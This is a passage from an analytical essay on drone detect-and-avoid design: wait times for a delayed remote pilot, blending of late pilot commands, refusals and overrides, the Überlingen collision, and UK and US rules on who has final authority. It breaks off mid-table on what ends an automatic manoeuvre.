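The aircraft that climbs at 1,000 feet per minute could have a fixed timeout of 15 seconds, starting when it detects an intruder 6 nautical miles away. This works at a closing speed of 400 knots, when the aircraft can wait 17 seconds. At 600 knots, it would meet the intruder 36 seconds after detection and should not wait at all. At 200 knots, it could wait 71 seconds, so with the fixed timeout the pilot would lose the decision 56 seconds earlier than necessary.

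A timeout that depends on the encounter avoids both errors if the aircraft measures the encounter correctly and updates the wait when the intruder changes course. But it is harder for the pilot to use, because the time to answer varies between encounters and can shrink while the pilot is reading the display. The display would therefore have to show the time remaining.

Scheff (2018), in *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)*, reviewed more than 100 standards, regulations and research papers for NASA and found both fixed time limits and limits that depend on the encounter. A draft RTCA requirement gave the aircraft at most five seconds to carry out an advisory. Research on small unmanned aircraft required the manoeuvre to start at a time and distance that would preserve the minimum separation. In Scheff's list of functions for automatic avoidance, the system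 allows time for the pilot to intervene only "if appropriate". The manufacturers Scheff interviewed complained that the available guidelines contained few firm performance figures.

Designers can combine the two approaches by starting a fixed timeout at the advisory instead of at first detection. TCAS II times its advisories by the estimated time to closest approach, so the start of a five-second timer would depend on the closing speed. This makes the timeout much less crude, but it still doesn't account for the aircraft's climb rate or the state of the link.

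### A map of wait times

*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) presents a method for calculating how long to wait in each situation. The method is for an aircraft that has an onboard system able to avoid traffic by itself and a link to the pilot with a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. Separate software, called an allocation agent, determines whether the aircraft waits for the pilot, follows the pilot's command or lets the onboard system take over.

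Like the developers of ACAS X, Tabassum and Bai model the encounter as a Markov decision process and solve it in advance. They describe the situation with six quantities: the intruder's relative position in two horizontal directions, the height difference, the intruder's speed and heading, and the relative vertical speed. They divide each quantity into a few ranges, or bins, which gives 72,000 combinations. At each one-second step, the aircraft either waits or manoeuvres.

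In the model, if the aircraft waits, the intruder may change its speed, heading or vertical speed at random, according to fixed probabilities. It is much more erratic than most real aircraft, which should make the method cautious. When the intruder moves horizontally, it turns at 5 degrees per second in 40% of the steps, while a standard turn is 3 degrees per second.

The method then scores each second of waiting:

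reward for waiting = 1 − the smaller of (1,220 / h) and (122 / v)

Here h is the predicted horizontal miss distance and v is the height difference, both in metres. The constants 1,220 and 122 are the desired horizontal and vertical separations, about 4,000 and 400 feet. The third constant, 1, is the reward for each second the pilot keeps control. Manoeuvring has a reward of zero and ends the process.

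If the intruder would pass 610 metres to the side and 61 metres above or below, both fractions equal 2 and the reward is −1. If it would pass 2,440 metres to the side at the same height, the first fraction is 0.5 and the reward is +0.5. The reward for waiting is negative only when both separations are too small, because enough separation in either direction keeps the aircraft apart.

Waiting now may put the aircraft in a dangerous position later, so the decision must account for more than the current second's reward. Tabassum and Bai use dynamic programming to add the expected rewards of later seconds, giving less weight to those further ahead. Since a manoeuvre is worth zero, the aircraft should wait as long as the expected total from waiting is positive.

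To turn these decisions into wait times, the researchers trace the possible paths from each situation to a loss of well clear, average their durations weighted by probability, and store the results in a map. The wait times range from 1 to 40 seconds, and most are between 5 and 10. They are shorter when the intruder is closer, when it is turning towards the aircraft, and when it approaches from ahead rather than overtaking.

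An average is a risky basis for a safety limit. If an intruder is equally likely to cause a loss of well clear after 2 seconds or after 8, the average is 5, but an aircraft that waits 5 seconds will be too late half the time. A low percentile of the times to loss of well clear would be safer.

The rule used in flight adds a safeguard against this. When no command has arrived, the aircraft keeps waiting only if

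- the map gives a wait time of at least 4 seconds, and
- a look-ahead calculation predicts no loss of well clear within a set number of seconds.

If the pilot does not respond within the wait time, the onboard system takes over. The agent looks up a new wait time whenever the situation changes, so a sudden turn by the intruder can end the wait.

The 4-second threshold reflects the expected link delay, and engineers could set it from past measurements of a given link. In the tests with a varying delay, the delay averaged about 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. More than 60% of answers would therefore take longer than 4 seconds, so an aircraft that starts waiting with only 4 seconds left will often have to stop waiting before the answer arrives.

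### What to do with a late command

By the time a command arrives, the situation that prompted it has changed. The agent first checks whether the manoeuvre is still safe and, if so, carries it out as ordered. If not, the agent uses what Tabassum and Bai call command blending. It extracts two facts from the command: whether the pilot wanted a horizontal or vertical manoeuvre, and in which direction. It then searches the onboard system's safe manoeuvres in this order:

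1. A manoeuvre of the same kind in the same direction, even if it has to be sharper.
2. A manoeuvre of the same kind in the other direction.
3. Any safe manoeuvre.

A pilot might order a 20-degree right turn that would have been enough six seconds earlier. The agent could replace it with a 45-degree right turn. If no right turn is still safe, the agent tries a left turn, and if that isn't safe either, a climb or descent.

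The first substitution clearly preserves what the pilot wanted, but the second is harder to justify. A pilot who turned right because of a thunderstorm or another aircraft on the left would probably prefer a climb to a left turn, yet the search puts the left turn first. The command contains the chosen direction but not the reason for it. Pilots could also mark some directions as forbidden, but this would slow their reply.

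### Ten thousand simulated encounters

Tabassum and Bai tested the method in 10,000 simulated four-minute encounters, comparing five combinations of link delay and waiting rule. The unmanned aircraft flew straight at a constant speed until it had to avoid an intruder. The intruders averaged about 100 metres per second (194 knots), and some turned, climbed or descended.

| Link delay | Waiting rule | Handovers to the onboard system | Pilot commands received | Commands overridden or blended |
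|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | Never wait | 78,842 | 795,163 | 8,344 |
| Varying, about 5 seconds on average | Never wait | 87,153 | 793,529 | 7,564 |
| 5 seconds | Always 5 seconds | 10,229 | 924,574 | 66,926 |
| 4 seconds | Map | 21,078 | 913,403 | 70,489 |
| Varying, about 5 seconds on average | Map | 10,278 | 921,993 | 68,019 |

Tabassum and Bai report that waiting reduced handovers by 83% on average, though the reductions they list for the three groups average 84%. They also report that aircraft received about 16% more pilot commands when they waited. No near mid-air collisions occurred. The average deviation from the planned route was almost the same in all five groups, about 1,690 metres horizontally and 183 metres vertically.

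The reduction in handovers is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison system hands control to the onboard system as soon as a command is missing. Almost any waiting rule would produce fewer handovers. The command counts probably include every simulation step in which a command was available. They can't be counts of separate pilot decisions, since 80 or 90 commands in a four-minute encounter would mean a new decision about every three seconds.

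The increase in commands received also overstates how much more control the pilot had. With a varying delay, the aircraft carried out 793,529 commands unchanged when it never waited and 853,974 when it used the map, an increase of 7.6%. Using the map reduced overrides from 7,564 to zero, but the software altered 68,019 commands by blending them because they arrived too late to be safe. It kept the kind of manoeuvre the pilot had chosen in all of these cases, and the direction in 84% of them.

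The results don't show that the map is better than a fixed timeout. Compared with the system that had a varying delay and never waited, a constant five-second wait reduced handovers by 88.3% and the map reduced them by 88.2%. The fixed wait had an advantage, because the link delay in that group was also five seconds. None of the five groups combined a fixed wait with a varying delay, which would have been a fair test. The map may still be safer in fast encounters, but the handover counts can't show that.

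### Did waiting make the encounters more dangerous?

The absence of near mid-air collisions is weaker evidence than 10,000 encounters would suggest, because most of the intruders would not have come that close anyway. The researchers drew the horizontal miss distance evenly from 0 to 2,750 metres and the vertical miss distance evenly from 915 metres below to 915 metres above. If the two were independent, only about 22 of the 10,000 encounters would have ended in a near mid-air collision without any avoidance. Zero failures in 22 cases is compatible with a failure rate of about one in eight. The system that never waited had no near mid-air collisions either, so this measure doesn't distinguish between the rules.

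Losses of well clear were more frequent and more informative. Tabassum and Bai report that the group with the map and a varying delay had the fewest encounters with a loss of well clear. But their estimate of the probability of losing well clear was 19% higher for this group than for the matching group that never waited. Both results can be correct because the estimate counts points along the flight path, and waiting may have led to fewer but longer losses.

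Most of these losses were shallow. The researchers scored each one by how far the intruder entered the well clear zone and how long it stayed, with a score below 2 counting as momentary and one above 10 as significant. The average was below 1 in every group, and the worst score was 3.79. About 98% of the encounters that lost well clear involved a fast intruder that turned towards the unmanned aircraft. A wait time calculated a few seconds earlier is most likely to be wrong in this case.

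Tabassum and Bai's risk category is not reliable. They classify a loss of well clear as "remote" on an FAA scale, at two to three per ten million flight hours. They calculated these figures by dividing the share of flight-path points without sufficient separation by the total number of simulated hours, so doubling the number of encounters would halve the apparent risk even if the aircraft behaved the same way. A single loss in their 667 simulated hours would be a rate of 1.5 per thousand hours, which is "frequent" on the same scale. Neither label describes ordinary flight, because the simulation consisted entirely of encounters.

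### Coarse bins and a simulated pilot

The map's bins are large for such short distances. Each one covers 250 metres in both horizontal directions and 100 metres in height. At a typical head-on closing speed of 155 metres per second, an intruder crosses a bin in 1.6 seconds. Two intruders in the same bin have the same wait time, even though their heights can differ by 330 feet, more than three times the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. Smaller bins would fix this, but halving their width in all six dimensions would make the map 64 times as large.

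The map also extends only 1,500 metres in each horizontal direction, which a typical head-on intruder covers in less than ten seconds. Most of the time available to ask the pilot comes earlier, when the aircraft are several miles apart. At the edge of the map, modified tau for such an intruder is only about 3 seconds, far below the 35-second limit, so if the intruder is also on course to pass too close, the look-ahead check should already forbid waiting. The check therefore probably matters more than the map in fast encounters.

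The simulated pilot is a more serious limitation. Its response times come from the MIT Lincoln Laboratory model, but it chooses manoeuvres with DAIDALUS, NASA's software for calculating detect and avoid guidance. It therefore can't recognise a false alarm, remember a controller's instruction or notice that the intruder is about to join an approach, which are the main reasons for asking a human. So although the simulations can show that waiting does little harm, they can't measure how much a pilot's answer improves the outcome.

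The result could also depend on how long the pilot takes to respond. Stroeve and colleagues found that results for ACAS Xu varied widely with the pilot model, and they recommend testing a broad range of pilot behaviour. Tests of a waiting rule should include pilots who answer after 20 seconds or not at all, because real pilots took 17 seconds to respond to a corrective alert, which is longer than most of the map's wait times.

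All five groups had a delayed but working link. The reward for waiting is the same whether an answer is likely or impossible, so the map would make an aircraft with no working link wait just as long as one whose pilot is about to reply. In every encounter, the aircraft without a link would lose time it could have used for a gentler manoeuvre. A designer could correct this by reducing the wait to zero when routine messages stop arriving, rather than when the link is officially declared lost. A very short interruption would then sometimes take a decision away from the pilot, but in the last minute before a possible collision, that is less harmful than delaying the manoeuvre.

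### Planning for the delay

The laboratory's project page, *Detect-and-Avoid with delayed pilot commands*, describes a version of the method that assumes a constant link delay. The 2021 simulations added varying delays, which are more realistic but harder to plan for.

Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in the guidance itself. They use model predictive control, which calculates the best sequence of actions over a period ahead and recalculates it as new data arrive. Their system recommends turn rates that keep several aircraft well clear of each other, taking into account the other aircraft's intended paths. It allows for both fixed and random delays between the guidance and the aircraft's response.

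The plan covers the whole period ahead, so it includes suitable actions for when the aircraft will respond. If a turn is likely to begin five seconds late, the system can plan from the position the aircraft will have reached by then. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues compare this approach with ACAS Xu, using measures that include loss of well clear. Better planning can make a late response less harmful, but in a fast encounter the available wait may be shorter than the delay, and the aircraft then has to act before the pilot's answer arrives.

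## Can the pilot forbid the manoeuvre, and who has the final say?

If the pilot objects to the manoeuvre in time, what the aircraft should do depends on the kind of objection. A refusal is an instruction to hold course that arrives before the manoeuvre begins. An override arrives during the manoeuvre and stops it. A contrary command replaces the manoeuvre with a different one, such as a descent instead of a climb. Silence is none of these, because it gives the aircraft no instruction.

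Suppose an unmanned aircraft and an airliner are flying towards each other at the same height and will meet in 30 seconds. The unmanned aircraft's advisory is to climb at 1,000 feet per minute, and the airliner's is to descend at 1,500. The table shows how far apart in height they pass, assuming both can change their vertical speed instantly. In the last column the airliner stays level, as the Boeing did in the Rotterdam simulation.

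| Remote pilot's response | Airliner descends | Airliner stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the aircraft climb | 1,250 feet | 500 feet |
| Stops the climb after 6 seconds | 850 feet | 100 feet |
| Refuses the climb beforehand | 750 feet | 0 |
| Orders a descent at 1,500 feet per minute after 6 seconds | 250 feet | 500 feet |
| Orders that descent at the start | 0 | 750 feet |

If the airliner descends, a refusal does little harm, but a contrary command can cause a collision. If the airliner stays level, the refusal causes the collision and the contrary command prevents it. The remote pilot can't be sure at the start what the other crew will do, and only following the advisory gives at least 500 feet of separation in both cases. The calculation leaves out anything that might make climbing a mistake, such as a third aircraft above.

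### Refusals that arrive too late

A pilot who refuses a manoeuvre is responding to the situation on the display, which has changed by the time the refusal reaches the aircraft. With the delays that DO-365 allows and the average pilot response time in NASA's June simulation, the command arrives about 5.4 seconds after the measurement. At a closing speed of 400 knots, the aircraft move about 3,600 feet closer in that time. If the pilot takes 17 seconds to think and consult the controller, the aircraft are more than two nautical miles closer when the command arrives.

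A pilot's refusal may be right when it is sent but out of date when it reaches the aircraft. Suppose an intruder is climbing towards the unmanned aircraft, and the pilot has heard the controller tell it to level off 1,000 feet below. The pilot refuses the avoiding manoeuvre as unnecessary. Two seconds later, before the refusal arrives, the intruder climbs through its assigned level. The unmanned aircraft now needs to manoeuvre, and if it has already begun to do so, the refusal acts as an override that the pilot never meant to give.

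The software may also have changed its proposal in the meantime. If it first proposed a climb and now proposes a descent, a "no" could apply to either. Tabassum and Bai's method can adjust a late command to make it safe, but a refusal contains no manoeuvre to adjust. A designer could label each proposal with a number and a time, and have the aircraft apply a refusal only to the proposal the pilot saw.

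An expiry time would help too, but the right length depends on the pilot's reason for forbidding the manoeuvre. A pilot who judges that the intruder isn't a threat can become wrong within seconds, while a hill on one side remains there however the intruder moves. The ground station could therefore offer separate commands, one that rejects the alert for a few seconds and one that rules out a direction until the pilot allows it again. Choosing between them would take the pilot longer, so the separate commands would be more useful at the early alerts than in the last half minute.

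### A protocol that separates silence, denial and inability

A protocol for a different problem shows how a system can distinguish between an operator's answers. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (Shoufan and Alkadi, 2021) considers drones that break the terms of their flight permission near a protected site, such as an airport. A counter-drone system can detect a drone and then jam it, catch it or shoot it down. Before the system takes any of these actions against the drone, the aviation authority contacts the drone's operator.

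If a drone has left its permitted area, the authority asks the operator to bring it back. The next step depends on the answer.

| Operator's answer | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| No reply | Orders the flight to stop and authorises interception after a time limit |
| Denies that the drone is outside the area | Assesses the risk, then either lets the flight finish or orders it to stop, with interception after a time limit |
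| Cannot bring the drone back | The same |
| Has brought the drone back | Asks the counter-drone system to check |
| Claims to have brought it back, but the check fails | Orders the flight to stop and authorises interception after a time limit |

The protocol is harsher when a drone transmits no identity. The counter-drone system then looks up who has permission to fly there, and the authority contacts that person, who may not be flying this drone. If the person doesn't reply, or says they are not flying, the authority approves immediate interception. An innocent operator whose identity transmitter has failed could lose the drone by missing one message.

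In this protocol, silence counts against the drone because the authority already has reason to suspect a violation. In a collision encounter, silence may only mean that the pilot is busy or the link is down. The safe default also differs. Stopping a suspect drone protects the site, but letting an aircraft continue on a collision course does nothing to prevent the collision.

The authority's way of handling a denial applies better to unmanned aircraft. It assesses the risk before deciding whether to accept the denial. An unmanned aircraft could likewise check a pilot's report of a "false alarm" against its own sensor data. If only a weak radar echo supports the alert, the aircraft could accept the pilot's judgement. If the radar, the transponder and the position broadcast all support the alert, the pilot is more likely to be wrong about the traffic, but may still be right about how best to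 avoid it.

Such an exchange takes time. In Shoufan and Alkadi's simulation, the authority resolved 250 simultaneous cases of missing identity in at most 7.5 seconds each. Scripts replaced the operators and everything ran on one computer, so an exchange with people would probably take longer. An aircraft that can wait only 17 seconds might have time for one question and answer, but probably not for a second round.

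### What each side knows

The main argument for giving the human the final say is that the pilot may have information about the situation that the automatic system lacks. The Rotterdam pilot knew that a programmed turn would resolve a conflict, and NASA's helicopter pilots stopped automatic manoeuvres that were taking them towards the ground. A pilot can also recognise a false alarm. A second argument is that it seems unfair to hold pilots responsible for a manoeuvre they had no power to prevent.

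The machine responds within a second and coordinates with the other aircraft, which the pilot can't do in that time. A person under pressure may also act on wrong information, or follow the more familiar of two conflicting instructions.

Pilots have much of their knowledge before an advisory appears in the last half minute, including the height of the terrain, the next turn on the route and the controller's plan. They could use this knowledge at the corrective alert or enter it beforehand as a restriction on the software. The best reason to keep an override during the final manoeuvre is that the pilot alone may know something unexpected.

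### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS II and were at 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The appendices, which begin with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, give the sequence of events to the second.

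| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | – | Controller orders a descent to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | – | Crew begins to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew complies | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew keeps descending |
| 29 | – | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent | – |
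| 13 | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take it in | – |
| 8 | – | TCAS orders a faster climb |

The Tupolev's crew heard the advisory. The copilot questioned the descent twice, but nobody in the cockpit pointed out that TCAS had priority over the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found the international and national rules of the time incomplete and partly contradictory.

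The controller was working alone at two screens while handling a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. The controller didn't know about either aircraft's advisory, and the radar screen could not show the Boeing's descent until 16 seconds after the Boeing received its advisory. At about that time, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

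The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Either instruction would have worked if everyone had followed the same system. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. In a dissenting statement published with the report, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the first advisories kept the aircraft safely apart when both crews followed them accurately.

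This makes clear priorities essential, and there are good reasons to put the advisory first. The two TCAS units had coordinated their advisories, while the controller had instructed one aircraft without knowing what the other was doing. A remote pilot who stops an automatic climb because a controller has ordered a descent could repeat the Tupolev crew's mistake, with the added delay of the link.

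Russia disputed part of this account, arguing in its statement that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the climb advisory because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. But the first advisory came two seconds after they began to descend, and about 16 seconds before the controller gave that information. The objection is stronger for the later advisory to climb faster, which came eight seconds before the collision.

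Russia also noted that the Boeing's crew was on the same radio frequency and could hear the controller ordering the Tupolev to descend. The crew might have used this information, which their TCAS lacked, to work out that both aircraft were descending. To act on it, they would have had to recognise which aircraft the order was for, conclude that the other crew would ignore its TCAS advisory, and depart from their own, all in about half a minute. The case for human judgement depends on pilots being able to do this reliably.

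### How often do pilots comply?

The problem continued after the rules were made clearer. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes an incident on 10 June 2011 in which an Airbus A319 and a small business jet came dangerously close over Switzerland. One crew followed its advisory at first, but then obeyed air traffic control instead. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and only 50 feet apart vertically.

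Two cases are too few to show how often crews disobey advisories, or how often they are right to. Accidents and serious incidents draw attention to bad refusals, but when a crew correctly ignores a faulty advisory, there may be nothing to investigate. NASA's simulations provide rates only for other kinds of pilots. Remote pilots complied with 94% of vertical advisories, while helicopter pilots in one hover condition failed to comply fully with 46% because of terrain.

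The second rate is evidence of poor advisories more than of poor pilots. Compliance figures from airline service should be interpreted with the same care, because they count both a crew that misses a good advisory and a crew that rejects a bad one as failing to comply. To judge who should have the final say, researchers would have to replay each encounter with the advisory followed and with it refused, and see which choice left the aircraft farther apart. Airliners in cruise are far above most terrain, so their crews should have good reasons to refuse less often than helicopter pilots near the ground. But airline crews may go years between advisories, whereas the simulator pilots received one every few minutes.

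### Final authority, with a duty to comply

ICAO's Rules of the Air, in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. The pilot may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary. US law similarly gives the pilot in command direct responsibility for the flight and final authority over it, and allows the pilot to break a flight rule as far as an emergency requires.

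This authority doesn't make an advisory optional. Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 BFU added that pilots should respond immediately and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. ICAO's procedures now include these duties, and under them controllers must not try to change an aircraft's flight path once its pilot has reported a manoeuvre under an advisory.

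A pilot who cannot safely climb may therefore decline to climb, but must not descend instead. In the example at the start of this section, if the airliner complies, declining to climb leaves 750 feet between the aircraft, while descending leaves none. The rule works less well when the other aircraft stays level, but a pilot can't assume it will.

The duty to report is a weak point for unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft manoeuvres automatically and its pilot is slow to notice, or has lost the link, the controller may keep issuing instructions that contradict the advisory. The BFU recommended in 2004 that ICAO develop a way to transmit advisories directly to controllers. Dutch controllers still lacked this in real operations at the time of the Rotterdam simulation.

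### Disarming and overriding automatic avoidance

A pilot's legal authority matters in practice only if the equipment accepts the pilot's command. Scheff's review for NASA collected the requirements and proposals that existed in 2018. A NATO airworthiness standard for unmanned helicopters supported giving the remote pilot a way to override or abort an automatic manoeuvre. Draft requirements from an RTCA committee included a ready way to disarm and rearm automatic avoidance without changing the autopilot's current mode. They also required the automation to keep following an advisory until one of several events occurred, such as a command to disengage.

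A pilot who disarms the system refuses every avoidance manoeuvre in advance, until they arm it again. This could be useful on an approach to parallel runways, where the pilot expects alerts that don't matter. The pilot can also easily forget that the system is disarmed. If the link fails while it is disarmed, the aircraft has neither a pilot nor automatic avoidance. A designer could have the system rearm itself when the link fails, but this would also cancel a restriction the pilot had imposed for a good reason, such as high ground nearby.

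US airworthiness rules for large crewed aeroplanes require that overriding the autopilot cannot create a hazard. Scheff lists this requirement as relevant to automatic avoidance. It is difficult to meet there because an override that lets the pilot stop a dangerous climb also lets the pilot stop a necessary one, which is a hazard. One compromise is to let a single command stop the manoeuvre and require a second, deliberate command to reverse it. The pilots in NASA's March experiment disliked a two-step override, but that override required the extra step for every new vertical command, not only for reversals.

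Letting the pilot veto a manoeuvre before it starts requires an earlier warning than letting the pilot override it once it has begun, and earlier warnings bring more false alarms. The evidence therefore favours the override for resolution advisories. The aircraft complies at once, and the pilot can stop the manoeuvre but can't easily reverse it. At the earlier alerts, the pilot has more time and more useful knowledge, so a refusal should normally stand until a collision threatens.

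### The Law Commission's recommendations

UK law already treats anyone who can intervene in an unmanned flight as its remote pilot. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published its final recommendations on 20 May 2026. The summary of its *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends keeping this definition of a remote pilot, even for a person who watches several automatic aircraft and intervenes only by exception. Some in the industry wanted a new legal role of "flight supervisor" for such people, but the Commission rejected this for now because the role would be hard to distinguish from that of a remote pilot.

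The Commission also recommends giving remote pilots the responsibilities of a pilot in command and, on commercial flights, the duties of the aircraft's commander. The remote pilot of a passenger aircraft would have to report every manoeuvre made in response to a resolution advisory, as airline commanders do now. A pilot who has lost the link may not know that a manoeuvre took place, so reporting depends on good records. The Commission recommends that these aircraft be able to detect and record information about accidents and near accidents.

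The Law Commission relies on a new part of ICAO's Annex 6 for operating rules on detect and avoid and the command link. It expected that part to apply from 26 November 2026. If ICAO postpones it to 2030, as its Air Navigation Commission has recommended, the UK will have to wait longer or write its own rules.

The pilot's power to break a rule for safety is harder to transfer to software. According to Canadian Lawyer's *UK Law Commission targets flying taxis in latest legal reform proposal*, the Law Commission's 2024 consultation considered whether a self-flying aircraft should have a similar power. In its final summary, the Commission notes that many rules of the air depend on human judgement, and recommends a forum of regulators, industry and other airspace users to work out how the rules should apply.

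None of this is law yet. According to the Law Commission's project page, *Aviation autonomy*, the recommendations are now with the Government for review. The Government's full response is due within a year of their publication, by May 2027.

### Part 108 in the United States

The proposed US rule for drones flying beyond their pilot's sight, known as Part 108, divides the pilot's role differently. The Department of Transportation describes it as a rule for low-altitude flights and the traffic services that support them. An FAA fact sheet lists two positions for organisations that need a full certificate: an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither position requires a pilot certificate.

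A flight coordinator could thus have the power to stop a manoeuvre without a pilot's training in when to use it. Not requiring that training may be reasonable if the drone avoids traffic reliably and the coordinator has few choices, such as landing it or sending it home. It is harder to justify if the coordinator can also refuse an avoiding manoeuvre.

The proposal would also change who has to give way. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to these drones in some circumstances, but not near airports and heliports, in class B and C airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. This matters for refusals because a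 coordinator who believes the drone has right of way has a reason to hold course, even though the other aircraft's pilot may never have seen the drone.

The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and reopened comments on right of way in January 2026. The final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026. The rule was still under review the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

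### Who is responsible when the link is dead?

A remote pilot without a link cannot observe, refuse or override the manoeuvre, so blaming that pilot because the aircraft climbed rather than descended would make little sense. The pilot can still be responsible for decisions made before the failure, such as the programmed route, and for actions that remain possible afterwards, such as telephoning the controller.

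UK rules do not cover a flight that changes between remotely piloted and autonomous phases. The Law Commission found too little information to recommend allowing such changes in general. If the Government allows them, the Commission wants the rules to specify the conditions for a transfer and who is legally responsible before, during and after it. Rules for an unplanned link failure need to be equally clear, because nobody can agree on a handover at the moment the link fails.

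For flights in which no pilot can intervene from the start, the Law Commission thinks responsibility should broadly move to the organisation operating the aircraft. Current rules for medium-risk flights require this operator to assign the remote pilot's duties, including avoiding collisions, to someone else. The Commission considers this unworkable when nobody can control the aircraft, and recommends instead requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft by itself. The operator would then be responsible for its choice of equipment, and no individual would be responsible for a decision that software made in a second.

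The same reasoning supports holding the organisation responsible for automatic avoidance during a lost link, because it chose to fly an aircraft that would act alone if the link failed. In the United States, Part 108 would make the operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, whether or not a flight coordinator could reach the drone.

Under strict liability, an airline must compensate injured passengers, and an aircraft's owner must pay for damage on the ground, even if neither was at fault. The Law Commission expects these rules to work for unmanned aircraft too. But a glider pilot injured in a collision with an unmanned aircraft is neither its passenger nor a person on the ground, and would probably have to prove that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective. That could be difficult if the software worked as designed and the design was reasonable. The Law Commission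 is reviewing product liability in a separate project that began in 2025.

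## What limits apply to a manoeuvre the aircraft authorises itself?

An organisation responsible for an unmanned aircraft needs to know beforehand what the aircraft can do without its pilot. Permission to "avoid a collision" is too vague, so the software needs rules for what may start a manoeuvre, which manoeuvres the aircraft may fly, when a manoeuvre must end, and who or what controls the aircraft afterwards. Scheff's 2018 review for NASA collected 235 relevant passages from standards, regulations and research. Many of the most specific passages come from draft requirements that RTCA's committee on unmanned aircraft, SC-228, wrote in June 2018.

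### What may start a manoeuvre

SC-228 defined automatic collision avoidance as a response to a TCAS resolution advisory without input from the pilot. Under this definition, the aircraft may manoeuvre on its own only to follow an advisory. It can't turn early to stay well clear of other traffic or choose its own avoidance manoeuvre. The advisory is a clear signal that engineers can test, and it comes about 25 seconds before the closest approach, according to FAA guidance in the review.

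Other documents in the review allow broader triggers. In a thesis on small unmanned aircraft, avoidance starts when the aircraft has failed to stay well clear. A 2008 research paper requires the aircraft to manoeuvre only for a real threat. That requirement is sensible, but the software has only sensor data, so the designer has to define "real threat" as something measurable, such as several radar echoes in a row.

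Suppose a radar scans once a second, shows a false echo in a given place in 10% of scans, and detects a real aircraft in 90%. Requiring three echoes in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm from any three scans to 0.1%, but the first three scans of a real aircraft will all detect it only 73% of the time. Even then, confirmation takes two extra seconds, during which two aircraft closing at 400 knots get 1,350 feet nearer. The calculation also assumes that errors in different scans are independent, but a hill can reflect the radar in every scan.

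Better software can reduce both missed threats and needless manoeuvres. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduces ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. In simulations, ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% and produced fewer unnecessary alerts. The amendment also covers ACAS Xo, which prevents unwanted alerts in special situations, such as parallel approaches, without disarming the whole system.

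### Which manoeuvres the aircraft may fly

The equipment determines whether the aircraft can turn as well as climb and descend. Scheff's list also limits how the aircraft flies the manoeuvre. The aircraft must follow the advisory promptly and accurately, and switching the automation on or off may disturb the flight path only slightly. The manoeuvre must not make the autopilot lose its navigation mode or the radio beam that guides it to the runway.

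The aims listed in the 2008 research paper include a miss distance of at least 500 feet and the smallest possible deviation from the planned route. These aims conflict because a wider miss usually needs a larger deviation. The list sets no maximum distance, duration or number of manoeuvres, although two aircraft in the ACAS Xu simulations were still turning away from each other after five minutes. A limit on repeated turns would also need to specify a safe alternative, because ending the avoidance manoeuvre could leave the aircraft on a collision course.

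The flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely, is a firmer limit. A NATO standard for light unmanned aircraft requires the aircraft to stay within the part of the envelope that its flight control system protects. This matters because an aircraft that climbs slowly can briefly climb faster by giving up speed:

height gained = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2g

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Ignoring drag, an aircraft that slows from 170 to 130 knots gains about 530 feet. That is enough for the 500-foot target in the earlier wait-time example, but it brings the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and leaves little speed to use if the advisory becomes stronger. The minimum speed that the designer sets for automatic avoidance limits how much speed the aircraft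 can convert into height. If the aircraft can't achieve the ordered manoeuvre within its limits, the draft requirements call for a warning to the pilot.

The system also withholds some or all advisories in what are called inhibit regions. TCAS II stops issuing advisories to descend below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and issues no advisories below about 1,000. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute from 1,500 feet reaches the 1,100-foot limit in 16 seconds, possibly before the intruder has passed. These limits prevent the system from directing the aircraft into the ground, but they also leave the aircraft without advisories just after take-off and just before landing.

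### What ends the manoeuvre

Under the draft requirements that Scheff lists, the automation keeps following an advisory until one of four conditions occurs.

| Condition | Example | What controls the aircraft next |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | The pilot switches the automation off | The pilot |
| Clear of conflict | TCAS II indicates that the danger has passed | The pilot, or an automatic return to course |
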